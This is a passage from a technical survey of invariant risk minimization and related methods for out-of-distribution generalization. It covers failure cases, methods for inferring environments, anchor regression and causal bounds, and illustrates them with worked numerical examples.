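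They also tested IRMv1 and MRI-v1 on a version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to an output of zero. A better optimization method raised IRMv1's test accuracy to 91%, about the same as MRI-v1's 90%. IRMv1's test risk was still 0.47, compared with 0.29 for MRI-v1 and 0.24 for a network trained on images in which color was unrelated to the label. As in the two-bit example, the two methods had similar accuracy but differed in confidence.

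The new condition assumes that the distributions of the label and the stable features do not change between environments. This assumption does not hold in the toxin example, where the variance of exposure was 1 at one hospital and 4 at the other. The average product of exposure and illness is then also 1 and 4, so MRI-v1 would reject the correct rule, which predicts illness from exposure. The only linear rules it would accept are multiples of $X_2 - X_1$, the difference between the blood marker and exposure. This difference contains only noise terms and carries no information about how much of the illness comes from exposure. MRI-v1 therefore fails when the variance of exposure changes, although predicting from causes is supposed to work under that kind of change.

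### Finite samples

The results so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, every measured correlation is slightly wrong, so even a truly invariant predictor will rarely satisfy the constraint exactly.

Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with three two-bit environments in which the digit's class differs from the label with probability 0.25 and the color differs from it with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. With these probabilities, the exact scaling condition leads to the invariant predictor. When they changed each probability by at most 0.005, about the typical error in estimating the 0.25 from 7,500 examples, the same condition led to the predictor that always outputs zero. The IRMv1 penalty gave similar results with and without the changes until its weight became large, when the solution suddenly switched to the zero predictor.

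One remedy is to allow a small total penalty, up to $\varepsilon$. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved that, for certain linear and polynomial models with unstable features, IRM then comes within a distance proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the desired predictor, while ERM remains biased however much data it has. The amount of data IRM needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes that the noise in the target has the same variance in every environment and that the number of environments grows with the number of inputs and the degree of the polynomial. Under covariate shift, neither method had a clear advantage.

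### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Large neural networks often *interpolate*, meaning that they classify every training example correctly. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that interpolation alone can prevent a classifier from being invariant, regardless of the training method.

In their model, an example with label $y = \pm 1$ has the mean

$$y\,\mu_c + \theta\,y\,\mu_s$$

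plus normally distributed noise. The stable signal is $\mu_c$, the unstable signal is $\mu_s$, and $\theta$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, sets the strength and direction of the unstable signal in each environment. This signal runs along a single direction, so two environments should be enough to expose it. Yet for suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, every learned linear classifier that separates the training data with a given margin has an error rate of at least 50% for some value of $\theta$, with a probability of at least 99%. The margin, meaning how far the examples lie from the decision boundary relative to their size, can be as small as one likes.

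The proof shows that, when there are far more dimensions than examples, the useful part of any learned classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples. To separate all of them, the classifier must put substantial total weight on the examples from the first environment, where the unstable signal has full strength. If this signal is sufficiently stronger than the stable one, the classifier depends on $\mu_s$ at least as much as on $\mu_c$. Some negative value of $\theta$ then cancels the stable signal.

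The classifier that uses only $\mu_c$ also separates the training data, so an invariant solution exists. The failure occurs because the training data do not contain enough information to distinguish this classifier from the others that fit. This limits any method that interpolates. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, Wald and colleagues found that IRMv1, V-REx, group DRO and two other methods all improved on ERM in low dimensions. In high dimensions, all five fitted the training data perfectly and lost this advantage.

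The IRMv1 penalty, which is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to a fixed classifier, disappears when a network memorizes its training data. If the loss is nonnegative and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, the squared gradient can't exceed $2L$ times the risk, so the penalty shrinks to zero as the risk does. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves under a similar smoothness assumption that IRMv1 can accept a representation built on spurious features.

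Wald and colleagues propose fixing this by enforcing invariance on data that the network hasn't fitted. Their method uses half the data to train a separate classifier for each of the two environments, and the other half to choose the two weights for combining the classifiers' outputs. It picks the weights that give the best predictions among those that give positive examples the same average output in both environments.

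Suppose that $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. With plenty of data, the separate classifiers are $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $\mu_c + 0.5\,\mu_s$. The constraint gives them weights of $-0.5$ and 1, and the combination is

$$-0.5\,(\mu_c + \mu_s) + (\mu_c + 0.5\,\mu_s) = 0.5\,\mu_c$$

The unstable signal has disappeared. The guarantee assumes that $\theta$ differs clearly between the environments and that both signals are strong enough relative to the noise. It covers linear classifiers with one unstable direction. With more unstable directions, two weights might not be enough to cancel them all.

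Wald and colleagues also tried the approach on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A penalty on the difference in false negative rates between the two backgrounds stopped working when an ordinary classifier had 1,000 or more features and could interpolate. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features.

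### When the stable features determine the label

Arjovsky and colleagues expected ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), to do well when people label pictures by looking at them. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that both ERM and invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail in such tasks.

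In their simplest example, a stable feature $x_1$ is 0 or 1 and the label always equals it. An unstable feature $x_2$, also 0 or 1 in training, matches $x_1$ most of the time. Consider the classifier that outputs 1 when

$$x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 > 0.75$$

This classifier makes no errors in any training environment, so no other classifier on the same features can do better, and it satisfies IRM's constraint for the error rate. It would still satisfy the constraint with infinitely many environments of this kind. But if $x_2$ can take the value $-5$ in a new environment, the classifier is wrong whenever $x_1 = 1$.

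Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues add an *information bottleneck*, which limits how much information the representation carries. If $x_2$ matches $x_1$ 90% of the time, the sum $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$ carries about 1.47 bits of information, while $x_1$ alone carries 1 bit and predicts the label just as well. Preferring the representation with less information therefore removes the unstable feature. The invariance constraint is still necessary when the stable features don't fully determine the label, because an unstable feature may then improve predictions on the training data.

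This repair assumes that any values the stable features take in the new environment could also have occurred in training. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues proved that without this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee success at linear classification. If a gap separates the two classes in the training data, many boundaries fit equally well, and the data don't determine which one is correct beyond the training range. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the training data can determine the slope of a line exactly.

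### Conditions under which IRM is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask when solving the full IRM problem gives the lowest worst-case risk. They use the setting that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues introduced, which includes every environment where the distribution of the target given some stable inputs $X_1$ stays the same. As in ICP, the whole distribution of the target given the features must match across environments, not only its average.

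They proved that IRM is optimal among continuous representations and classifiers if

- every representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments;
- the training environments together cover all values of $X_1$;
- the representation has more dimensions than $X_1$; and
- the distribution of the target given $X_1$ has a continuous density.

For classification, the last condition is instead that at least two labels must be possible for every value of $X_1$. This excludes the case in which the stable features determine the label.

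A developer can satisfy the condition on dimensions by choosing a large enough network. The condition that training reveals every invariance is much harder to satisfy, and the example with means $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ violates it. Toyota and Fukumizu know of no general way to guarantee that condition in their setting. Their theorem also assumes that the developer can solve the full problem, so it does not cover IRMv1.

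Kamath and colleagues showed that full IRM can identify every invariance from almost any two environments if the inputs and labels take only finitely many values and their probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters (smooth enough that their values in a small region determine them everywhere). Two environments are enough because there are only finitely many ways to group finitely many inputs, and an unstable grouping is very unlikely to match across both environments by chance. The threshold $E > d_e$ arises with continuous features because there are infinitely many directions to choose from, and some of them will match whenever there are too few environments. The two-environment result does not carry over to the scaling test behind IRMv1, for which the proof needs a continuous range of training environments.

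Even when training reveals every invariance, IRM may choose the wrong one of several invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues construct two features, each equal to $-1$, 0 or 1. The best prediction from either feature alone is 0.3 times its value in every environment, but no fixed rule that uses both is invariant. IRM chooses the second feature because it is rarely zero in training and so predicts better there. In a new environment, the second feature may almost always be zero, which raises its loss to nearly 0.50, the loss from always predicting zero, while the first feature's loss is 0.47 in every environment. The theorem by Toyota and Fukumizu avoids this problem because in their setting every invariant representation depends only on $X_1$.

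Newer guarantees still assume much of what the counterexamples call into question. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) adds an IRM-style penalty to a model that generates the outcomes of hypothetical interventions. It proves that the trained model approaches the best invariant model in its class, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the training objective already targets a causally invariant problem. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* uses an algorithm called Neural-TR to search for the worst-case risk of a trained IRM classifier. This does not require IRM to have found a stable predictor, but the user must supply assumptions about which mechanisms can change.

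## How many training environments are needed and where they come from

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem assumes that the training environments expose every unstable feature. Each unstable feature's relation to the target must differ between at least two environments, while the stable features' relation to the target must stay the same in all of them.

Colored MNIST shows how easily a set of environments can fail. In its pooled training data, the label matches the digit's class 75% of the time and the color 85% of the time. Suppose we code the labels, digit classes and colors as 0 and 1, and divide the same images into two environments in three different ways:

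| How the images are divided | Probability of label 1 if the color is 1 | Probability of label 1 if the digit's class is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| At random | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| By color | 0.85 in one; no such images in the other | 0.94 and 0.35 |

A random split creates no variation. Color looks as stable as the digit, so IRM would use both features, just as ordinary training does.

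Splitting by color is worse, because color in this dataset is an effect of the label. An image with digit class 1 is much more likely to have label 1 if its color agrees with that label. The relationship between digit and label therefore differs between the two environments, and the digit alone fails IRM's constraint. A representation that includes color passes trivially, because the two environments have no feature values in common. IRM would therefore reject the digit-only rule and accept one that uses color, which it was designed to avoid.

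A feature can also be constant in all the training environments but unstable elsewhere. Suppose dermatologists at every training hospital draw a ring of ink around moles that worry them. Imagine a second world in which the ring is natural pigment and a symptom of the disease. The photographs and labels could be identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these data must return the same rule in both. A rule that uses the ring fails in the first world at a clinic where nobody draws on patients, while a rule that leaves it out discards a real symptom in the second. More hospitals with the same habit wouldn't help, so someone has to know what the ring is or find a clinic without one.

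### Counting environments

In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more environments than there are unstable dimensions. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many environments a learner needs if they are drawn at random from some population. They assume that some available rule has a fairly low error, say 25%, in every environment, and they make no causal assumptions. The goal is to find a rule whose error is at most slightly higher, say 30%, in all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of environments.

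The method picks the rule with the smallest worst-case error over the training environments, as group DRO does. Ordinary training can fail at this task because it minimizes only the average error.

The number of environments matters because a bad rule can pass in a few of them by chance. A rule that exceeds the 30% limit in a tenth of all environments will pass in two random environments 81% of the time, but in all 44 of a larger sample only about 1% of the time. With 1,000 candidate rules, it takes about 110 environments to be 99% sure of catching every rule that exceeds the limit at least that often.

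Most classes of rules are infinite, so Dwork and colleagues replace the number of rules with a quantity they call the *domain shattering dimension*, $d$. This is the size of the largest set of environments for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of success and failure. Success means an error below $\tau - \alpha$ and failure an error above $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the limit (30% here) and $\alpha$ is a margin (5%). With $n$ training environments and probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule exceeds the limit in at most a fraction

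$$\gamma = O\!\left(\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

of environments. The number of environments needed therefore grows roughly as $d/\gamma$. A lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general, though it applies to a slightly enlarged family of environments and a somewhat stricter error limit.

If no rule's error differs by more than $\alpha$ between any two environments, $d$ is at most 1. In general, $d$ is at most a constant times $D\log(1/\alpha)$, where $D$ is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. So any class learnable in one environment is also learnable across environments in this sense. The exact value of $d$ is usually hard to compute, which limits the theorem's use in planning a dataset.

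The learner also needs enough data to estimate each rule's error in each environment. Up to a constant factor, $(D + \log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ samples per environment are enough to estimate all the errors to within $\varepsilon$. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, claims that this requirement falls toward a fixed minimum as the number of environments grows. The proof is wrong because it assumes that one rule fitted to all the environments does at least as well on average as a separate rule fitted to each. If half the environments have opposite labels from the rest, separate rules may make no errors, while any one rule used in all of them averages 50% error, however much data there is.

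The guarantee of Dwork and colleagues covers only new environments from the same population as the training environments, and *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) makes the same assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for a new hospital in a large network, but it is implausible for Colored MNIST. Color there matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments but 10% of the time in the test environment, where Group DRO failed.

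### Inferring environments from pooled data

Often nobody has recorded the environments. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that clinical datasets often lack reliable or relevant information about where their data came from. Even when device and hospital numbers are plentiful, it may be unclear which of them should define the environments, as Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. Their method, EIIL, infers environments from the inputs and labels in three steps:

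1. Train an ordinary classifier as a reference model.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty of the reference model as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the resulting environments with IRM or group DRO.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies mostly on color. The ideal second step then puts the images whose color matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The digit predicts the label 75% of the time in both, but the accuracy of color differs far more between these environments (100% and 0%) than between the original ones (80% and 90%). Creager and colleagues found that IRM did better with the inferred environments than with the original ones.

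The method depends on the reference model relying on unstable features. If it uses stable features too, the split may not isolate the unstable ones. Maximizing the violation of IRM's full constraint can also produce a bad split. For a model that uses color, putting all images with label 1 in one environment and all those with label 0 in the other violates the constraint as strongly as a useful split would, but it makes the digit useless too. On Colored MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty avoids this split because color is equally accurate for both labels, so rescaling the predictions would help in neither environment.

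If the reference model trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions and stops making the mistakes that reveal them. Developers usually use validation data with known environments to decide when to stop training, although the method is meant to work without that information. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports results on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images pasted onto land or water backgrounds. EIIL's accuracy on the worst group was 78.7% when the validation data had known environments and 64.5% when it did not, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training without known environments.

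Their own method, XRM, avoids the problem by judging each example with a network that didn't train on it:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, and train each network only on its own half.
2. During training, compare each example's label with the prediction of the network that has not trained on it. If they differ, replace the label with the predicted class, with a probability that rises with the network's confidence $p$. With two classes, this probability is $2p - 1$, so a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time.
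3. Repeat this with different training settings, and keep the pair of networks with the most changed labels at the end.
4. Put every example whose original label either network gets wrong in one environment, and all the others in the second.

The changed labels make both networks rely more on the misleading feature. If one network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the other soon trains on it as a landbird. In the Waterbirds dataset, almost all the changed labels belonged to the two small groups of birds on the wrong background.

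Pezeshki and colleagues then trained group DRO on the inferred environments for seven datasets. Its average worst-group accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 70.1% using human annotations and 61.6% using only class labels. The advantage over human annotations came entirely from a version of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the environments inferred by XRM almost matched human annotations, averaging 79.5% against 80.1%, while class labels alone gave 70.3%.

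### Two processes with the same data

These results depend on networks learning the misleading feature first. Lin, Tan and colleagues proved in *ZIN* (2022) that without some assumption of this sort, no method can infer the right environments from inputs and labels alone.

They compare two ways of generating colored digits. In the first, Colored MNIST, the digit predicts the label equally well in every environment. In the second, the color does, matching the label 85% of the time, while the digit matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. When the environments contribute equally, the pooled data have the same distribution in both cases: both features match the label 63.75% of the time, only the color 21.25%, only the digit 11.25%, and neither 3.75%. A method given only the pooled data therefore can't determine which feature to discard.

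Lin and colleagues tested several methods on both datasets, with the unstable feature matching the label only 10% of the time in the test:

| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, digit stable | Test accuracy, color stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeds on the first dataset and fails on the second because it discards color. Pezeshki and colleagues report the same weakness in XRM, which reached 71% on the first kind of dataset but 57% on the second, where ordinary training reached 85%. The general theorem is that for any pooled distribution of this type, another process with different stable features produces the same distribution.

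The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose is extra information $Z$ about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. Their method, also called ZIN, divides the data using only $Z$. It searches for the division that makes the model's invariance penalty largest, while training the model to keep its loss and the penalty small. To find the stable features $X_v$, it needs two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ be the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss given some information, and let $\rho(Z)$ be the environment assigned on the basis of $Z$. The first condition is that, for every possible division $\rho$,

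$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

so $Z$ adds nothing once we know the stable features. The second is that, for each unstable feature $X_k$, some division gives

$$H(Y \mid X_k) - H(Y \mid X_k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0$$

These two conditions are the requirements from the start of this section in mathematical form. Lin and colleagues proved that, under some further assumptions, the conditions are necessary and sufficient for their method to work. A direct cause or effect of the target can't serve as $Z$, because it carries information about the target beyond what the stable features provide. The label itself also can't serve as $Z$, and an index can't if it lets the method assign each example to any environment, as EIIL does.

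Their experiments illustrate both conditions. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to detect smiles in data where smiling correlated with gender. ZIN had no gender labels but used annotations such as "young" or "eyeglasses". With one annotation, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. With seven it reached 67.3%, and IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. In another task, models learned to classify land cover on other continents and were tested on Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ but 62.5% with climate, which itself helps predict land cover.

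Newer methods are still subject to the impossibility result. The method in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also relies on extra variables when environment labels are missing. The guarantees in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) hold even if no stable relation exists, so they can't show that the method has found one.

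### Reading the environment from unlabeled inputs

Another proposal lets the prediction rule change with the environment. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues suggested in *Context is Environment* (2024) that a model could use unlabeled inputs from a new environment as context for its predictions there.

The toxin example shows what such inputs can reveal. A new hospital has no records of how ill its patients were, but it has their exposures $X_1$ and blood marker readings $X_2$. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ contains only noise, with variance 1 from the illness and $s$ from the laboratory. These data therefore reveal $s$, and with it the best rule for predicting the illness:

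$$\hat Y = \frac{s}{1+s}\,X_1 + \frac{1}{1+s}\,X_2$$

Its mean squared error is $s/(1+s)$, which is always below the exposure rule's error of 1. Even at the bad laboratory ($s = 25$), it is 0.96. The model can safely use an unstable feature here because it has information about how reliable that feature is.

This works only if the laboratory is what changed. If $X_2 - X_1$ has a variance of 26, the laboratory may be bad, and the marker should then have a weight of 0.04. But the laboratory may be as good as before and the illness more variable, and then the weight should be 0.99. Unlabeled data can't distinguish these cases, so the model still depends on a fixed relation between what the inputs look like and which rule is right. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether unlabeled data from the new environment could reduce the number of training environments a learner needs.

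### Broad data as a substitute for invariance

These difficulties might disappear if the training data were broad enough. Lopez-Paz calls this the main counterargument to an invariance principle and identifies it with the "scaling hypothesis." On this view, enough data would include every correlation under every environment, so a model would learn through ordinary training which correlations are reliable.

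In the example of cows and camels, ordinary training selected the background rule over the shape rule because the background rule's average error in the two training countries was three points lower. If more than 4% of the training pictures came from the third country, where the background is usually misleading, the shape rule would have the lower average error and ordinary training would select it instead. Nobody would need to label the pictures by country or know that the background is misleading.

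Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so people will always use models partly outside the training distribution. This seems right, but it's also a problem for invariance methods, which learn from past environments too. If a relation held throughout the training data and then breaks, neither an invariance method nor ordinary training would reveal this in advance. But an invariance method may need less variation. A change from 80% to 90% in how often the background matches the label can be enough to expose the background as unstable, while ordinary training needs a good number of pictures in which the two don't match.

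This advantage depends on choosing suitable environments, and Lopez-Paz accepts the philosopher Federica Russo's view that no general recipe for this exists. Lin and colleagues used time as extra information in some experiments, but it can be a poor choice for a model that keeps learning from new data. Lopez-Paz warns that treating periods of time as environments would make such a model discard new patterns because they did not hold in the past.

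## The accuracy lost by ignoring unstable features, and ways to lose less

Even a correct causal rule can lose accuracy because it ignores features that usually help. In the toxin example, the exposure rule has an error of 1. The two-variable rule, which also uses the blood marker, has an error of 0.2 at the good laboratory, and its error stays lower than the exposure rule's until the laboratory's noise variance $s$ passes 1.5.

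Whether that loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often laboratories are bad and how bad they get. Suppose most hospitals have good laboratories and the rest have $s = 25$, where the two-variable rule's error is 16.04. The exposure rule then has the lower average error if more than about 5% of hospitals have bad laboratories. If the bad laboratories only have $s = 4$, the share must exceed a third.

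If a developer who cares about the worst case also knows an upper limit on $s$, the rule with the lowest worst-case error is the best rule for a laboratory at that limit. With a limit of 4, this rule gives the marker a weight of 0.2 and exposure a weight of 0.8. Its error is 0.65 at the good laboratory and 0.80 at the worst one. The worst-case error is below 1 for every finite limit, so the exposure rule is the best choice only if the laboratory could be arbitrarily bad. Several methods try to use such limits to recover some of the lost accuracy.

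### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a method with a setting for how large a shift the rule should withstand. It needs an *anchor* $A$, a recorded variable that affects the others but that none of them affects, such as the hospital or the date. The method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict, written $P_A$, and the remainder:

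$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right]$$

If the anchor is the hospital, the second term measures whether predictions are too high on average at some hospitals and too low at others. At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so anchor regression is the same as empirical risk minimization (ERM). A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

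Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in a linear causal model, this objective equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the same directions as those the anchor caused during training, and up to about $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large.

For example, suppose two laboratories are equally precise ($s = 0.25$), but one reads 1 unit too high and the other 1 unit too low. If the marker has weight $w$ and exposure $1 - w$, the objective is

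$$(1-w)^2 + 0.25\,w^2 + \gamma w^2$$

which is smallest at $w = 1/(1.25 + \gamma)$. The rule then has the lowest worst-case error for laboratories that are off by up to $\sqrt\gamma$ units:

| $\gamma$ | Weight on the marker | Error, no offset | Error, offset 1 | Error, offset 2 | Error, offset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 5.30 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.57 |
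| 25 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the method approaches the instrumental-variable estimate. That estimate is the causal rule if the anchor affects the target only through the features, as it does here.

Anchor regression can also help when a hidden variable affects both the feature and the target. In an example from the same paper, the causal slope is 1, but confounding raises the ordinary regression slope to 1.67. If a new environment shifts the feature by 1.8 units, predicting with the causal slope gives a mean squared error of 5.00, compared with 4.66 for ordinary regression and about 4.29 for anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$. The causal slope gives a lower error than anchor regression only when the shift exceeds about 3.5 units.

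The anchor may even affect the target or the hidden variable directly. The limit is then no longer the causal rule, but the guarantee still holds for the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the hidden variable shifts and the causal rule does worse than both ordinary and anchor regression at every shift size, because it is robust to changes in the features rather than in the hidden variable.

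*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) lists three requirements for this guarantee: the user must observe the anchor, the model must be linear, and the shifts must be additive. It proposes a related penalty for more general changes. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) had already extended anchor regression to changes in variance, with a method called DRIG. In the toxin example, suppose equal amounts of data come from laboratories with $s = 0.25$ and $s = 1$, and the first is the reference. DRIG then protects against any $s$ up to $0.25 + 0.375\gamma$. At $\gamma = 10$ this limit is 4, which gives the marker a weight of 0.2, as calculated above. If only averages differ between environments, DRIG is identical to anchor regression.

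Gains on real data have been modest. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) used the source dataset as the anchor and predicted patients' creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. A version based on boosted decision trees reduced the mean squared error by around 1% on four new datasets and 3% on a fifth, from a pediatric unit. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% on three datasets.

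### Shifts in directions that training never showed

No value of $\gamma$ protects against a shift in a direction that did not vary in training. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) ask what the best possible rule is in that case.

Suppose dust and a solvent may both cause an illness, and neither affects the other. Poverty, which nobody recorded, is related to all three. The training towns differ only in their average dust levels. These differences reveal the causal effect of dust, but the correlation between solvent and illness could come from the solvent or from poverty. Many causal models therefore fit the data equally well but give different predictions for a town with much more solvent. The worst-case error of a prediction rule is *partially identified*, which means the data narrow it down to a set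 of possible values.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang take the largest value in this set, which they call the *worst-case robust risk*. They assume a linear model with additive shifts. For a rule with weights $\beta$, this risk is

$$\gamma'\left(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top\beta\|\right)^2 + \gamma\,(\beta^S - \beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}\,(\beta^S - \beta) + \mathcal{R}_0(\beta)$$

The last term is the error in a reference environment without shifts. The middle term covers shifts in directions seen in training. In it, $\beta^S$ is the part of the causal weights that the data determine, and $\gamma M_{\text{seen}}$ bounds those shifts. In the first term, $R$ contains the new directions, $\gamma'$ is the largest squared shift in them, and $C_{\ker}$ bounds the part of the causal weights that the data leave undetermined.

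If the solvent's true effect lies between $-1$ and 1, then $C_{\ker} = 1$. A rule that gives solvent a weight of 0.5 could be wrong about its effect by as much as 1.5, so a shift of 3 units could add up to $9 \times 1.5^2 = 20.25$ to the squared error. A weight of zero lowers this maximum to 9. No rule can achieve a lower maximum on this term, because the true effect could be either $-1$ or 1.

The lowest achievable worst-case error levels off as shifts grow if they are all in familiar directions, but keeps growing in proportion to $\gamma'$ if any are in a new direction, unless the data already determine the causal weights in that direction. Once $\gamma'$ is large enough, the best rule ignores the new directions entirely. For smaller shifts, it uses some of the information in them, so it falls between ordinary regression and a rule that ignores them.

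Kostin, Gnecco and Yang tested this on gene activity in single cells. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three others most correlated with it, training on ordinary cells plus cells in which an experiment had suppressed one of the three predictors. When the test cells had the same gene suppressed, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When a third or more of the test cells had a different predictor suppressed, both did worse than ordinary regression. In those tests, the rule that allowed for unseen directions did better than all three, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts. The result is encouraging because real data need not follow the linear model, but the rule still needs a bound on effects that nobody has measured.

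### Bounding the error from a causal graph

A causal graph can replace the bound on the size of a shift. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim start from selection diagrams, which show the graph and mark which mechanisms may differ between each training environment and the target. They look for the largest error a given classifier could have in any target consistent with the diagrams and the training data.

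With discrete variables, this search covers every possible model because there are only finitely many functions. If a binary feature $X$ affects a binary label $Y$, there are four possible functions for $Y$, which make it always 0, always 1, equal to $X$, or the opposite of $X$. A model of the two variables, including any hidden confounding, is a set of eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of $X$ and a function for $Y$. The training data and the shared mechanisms impose linear equations on these probabilities, and a standard optimization program finds the largest possible error.

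In one example, a classifier has errors of about 11% and 6% in two training environments. The target shares the label's mechanism with one environment and the feature's mechanism with the other, but differs from both. The classifier's worst-case error on the target is 18%. A developer could use this figure to accept or reject the classifier without any data from the target.

For larger problems, the researchers represent each mechanism with a neural network and use the same network for all environments that share a mechanism. With unlimited data, the bound is correct if the search finds the true maximum. A search that stops before reaching that maximum makes the bound too low, and therefore too optimistic.

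Another of their examples shows that predicting from causes can be needlessly cautious even when the shifts are unlimited. Ten binary causes determine a label, which random noise then flips 20% of the time. A feature $W$ indicates almost perfectly whether the label was flipped, but its mechanism can change. A feature $Z$ copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise, and its mechanism is fixed. Predicting from the causes and $W$ gives an error of at most 4% in training but 49% in one possible target. Predicting from the causes alone gives an error of 20% everywhere. Predicting from $Z$ alone gives an error of at most 5% in all three environments, even though $Z$ is an effect of the label.

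The search gave a worst-case error of 90% for the classifier that uses $W$ and 5% for the one that uses $Z$. Both figures seem too low. If $W$ came to indicate the opposite of the truth, the first classifier would always be wrong. If the causes also stopped varying in the right way, $W$ would always disagree with the label, and the second classifier would be wrong 10% of the time. $Z$ is still the better choice, but the example shows why a numerical bound like this needs checking.

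The same search can help train a classifier. *Causal robust optimization* finds a target on which the current classifier does badly, generates data from it, and retrains the classifier to minimize its largest error on all the datasets generated so far. It repeats these steps until the worst case stops getting worse. On Colored MNIST, with color as the mechanism that could change, the worst-case errors were 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO, 65% for invariant risk minimization (IRM), and about 25% for causal robust optimization, which is the lowest possible given the label noise. This is not a direct comparison, because causal robust optimization was given the mechanism that could change and the other methods were not.

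### A few labels from the new environment

In their 2026 paper on domain adaptation, Kostin and colleagues study whether causal knowledge still helps when a developer can label some examples from the target environment. They start with a collection of feature sets that might be invariant and train one linear predictor on each set, using plentiful source data. They then use the labeled target examples to help choose among these predictors.

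The difficulty of the choice depends on the *risk margin*. If $h_I$ is the predictor that uses feature set $I$, $h_{I^*}$ is the best candidate, and $R_Q$ is the risk in the target environment, the margin of $I$ is

$$\Delta_I = R_Q(h_I) - R_Q(h_{I^*})$$

An obvious approach is to pick the candidate with the lowest error on the $n$ target examples. With $M$ candidates, the guarantee for this approach has an error term of order $\sqrt{\log M / n}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Kostin and colleagues reduce the term to order $\log M / n$ with a procedure in two stages:

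1. Use half the target examples to fit an ordinary regression, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none remain, return the regression.
2. Use the other half to compute a weighted average of the remaining candidates. Discard candidates too far from this average, and repeat until the collection stops shrinking. If a round would discard all of them, return the closest one instead of the average.

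Let $d$ be the number of features and $\varepsilon^*$ the amount by which the best candidate's risk exceeds that of the best linear rule for the target. If $\varepsilon^*$ is small and source data are unlimited, the procedure's excess risk is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{d}{n},\;\; \varepsilon^* + \frac{\log M}{n}\right\}$$

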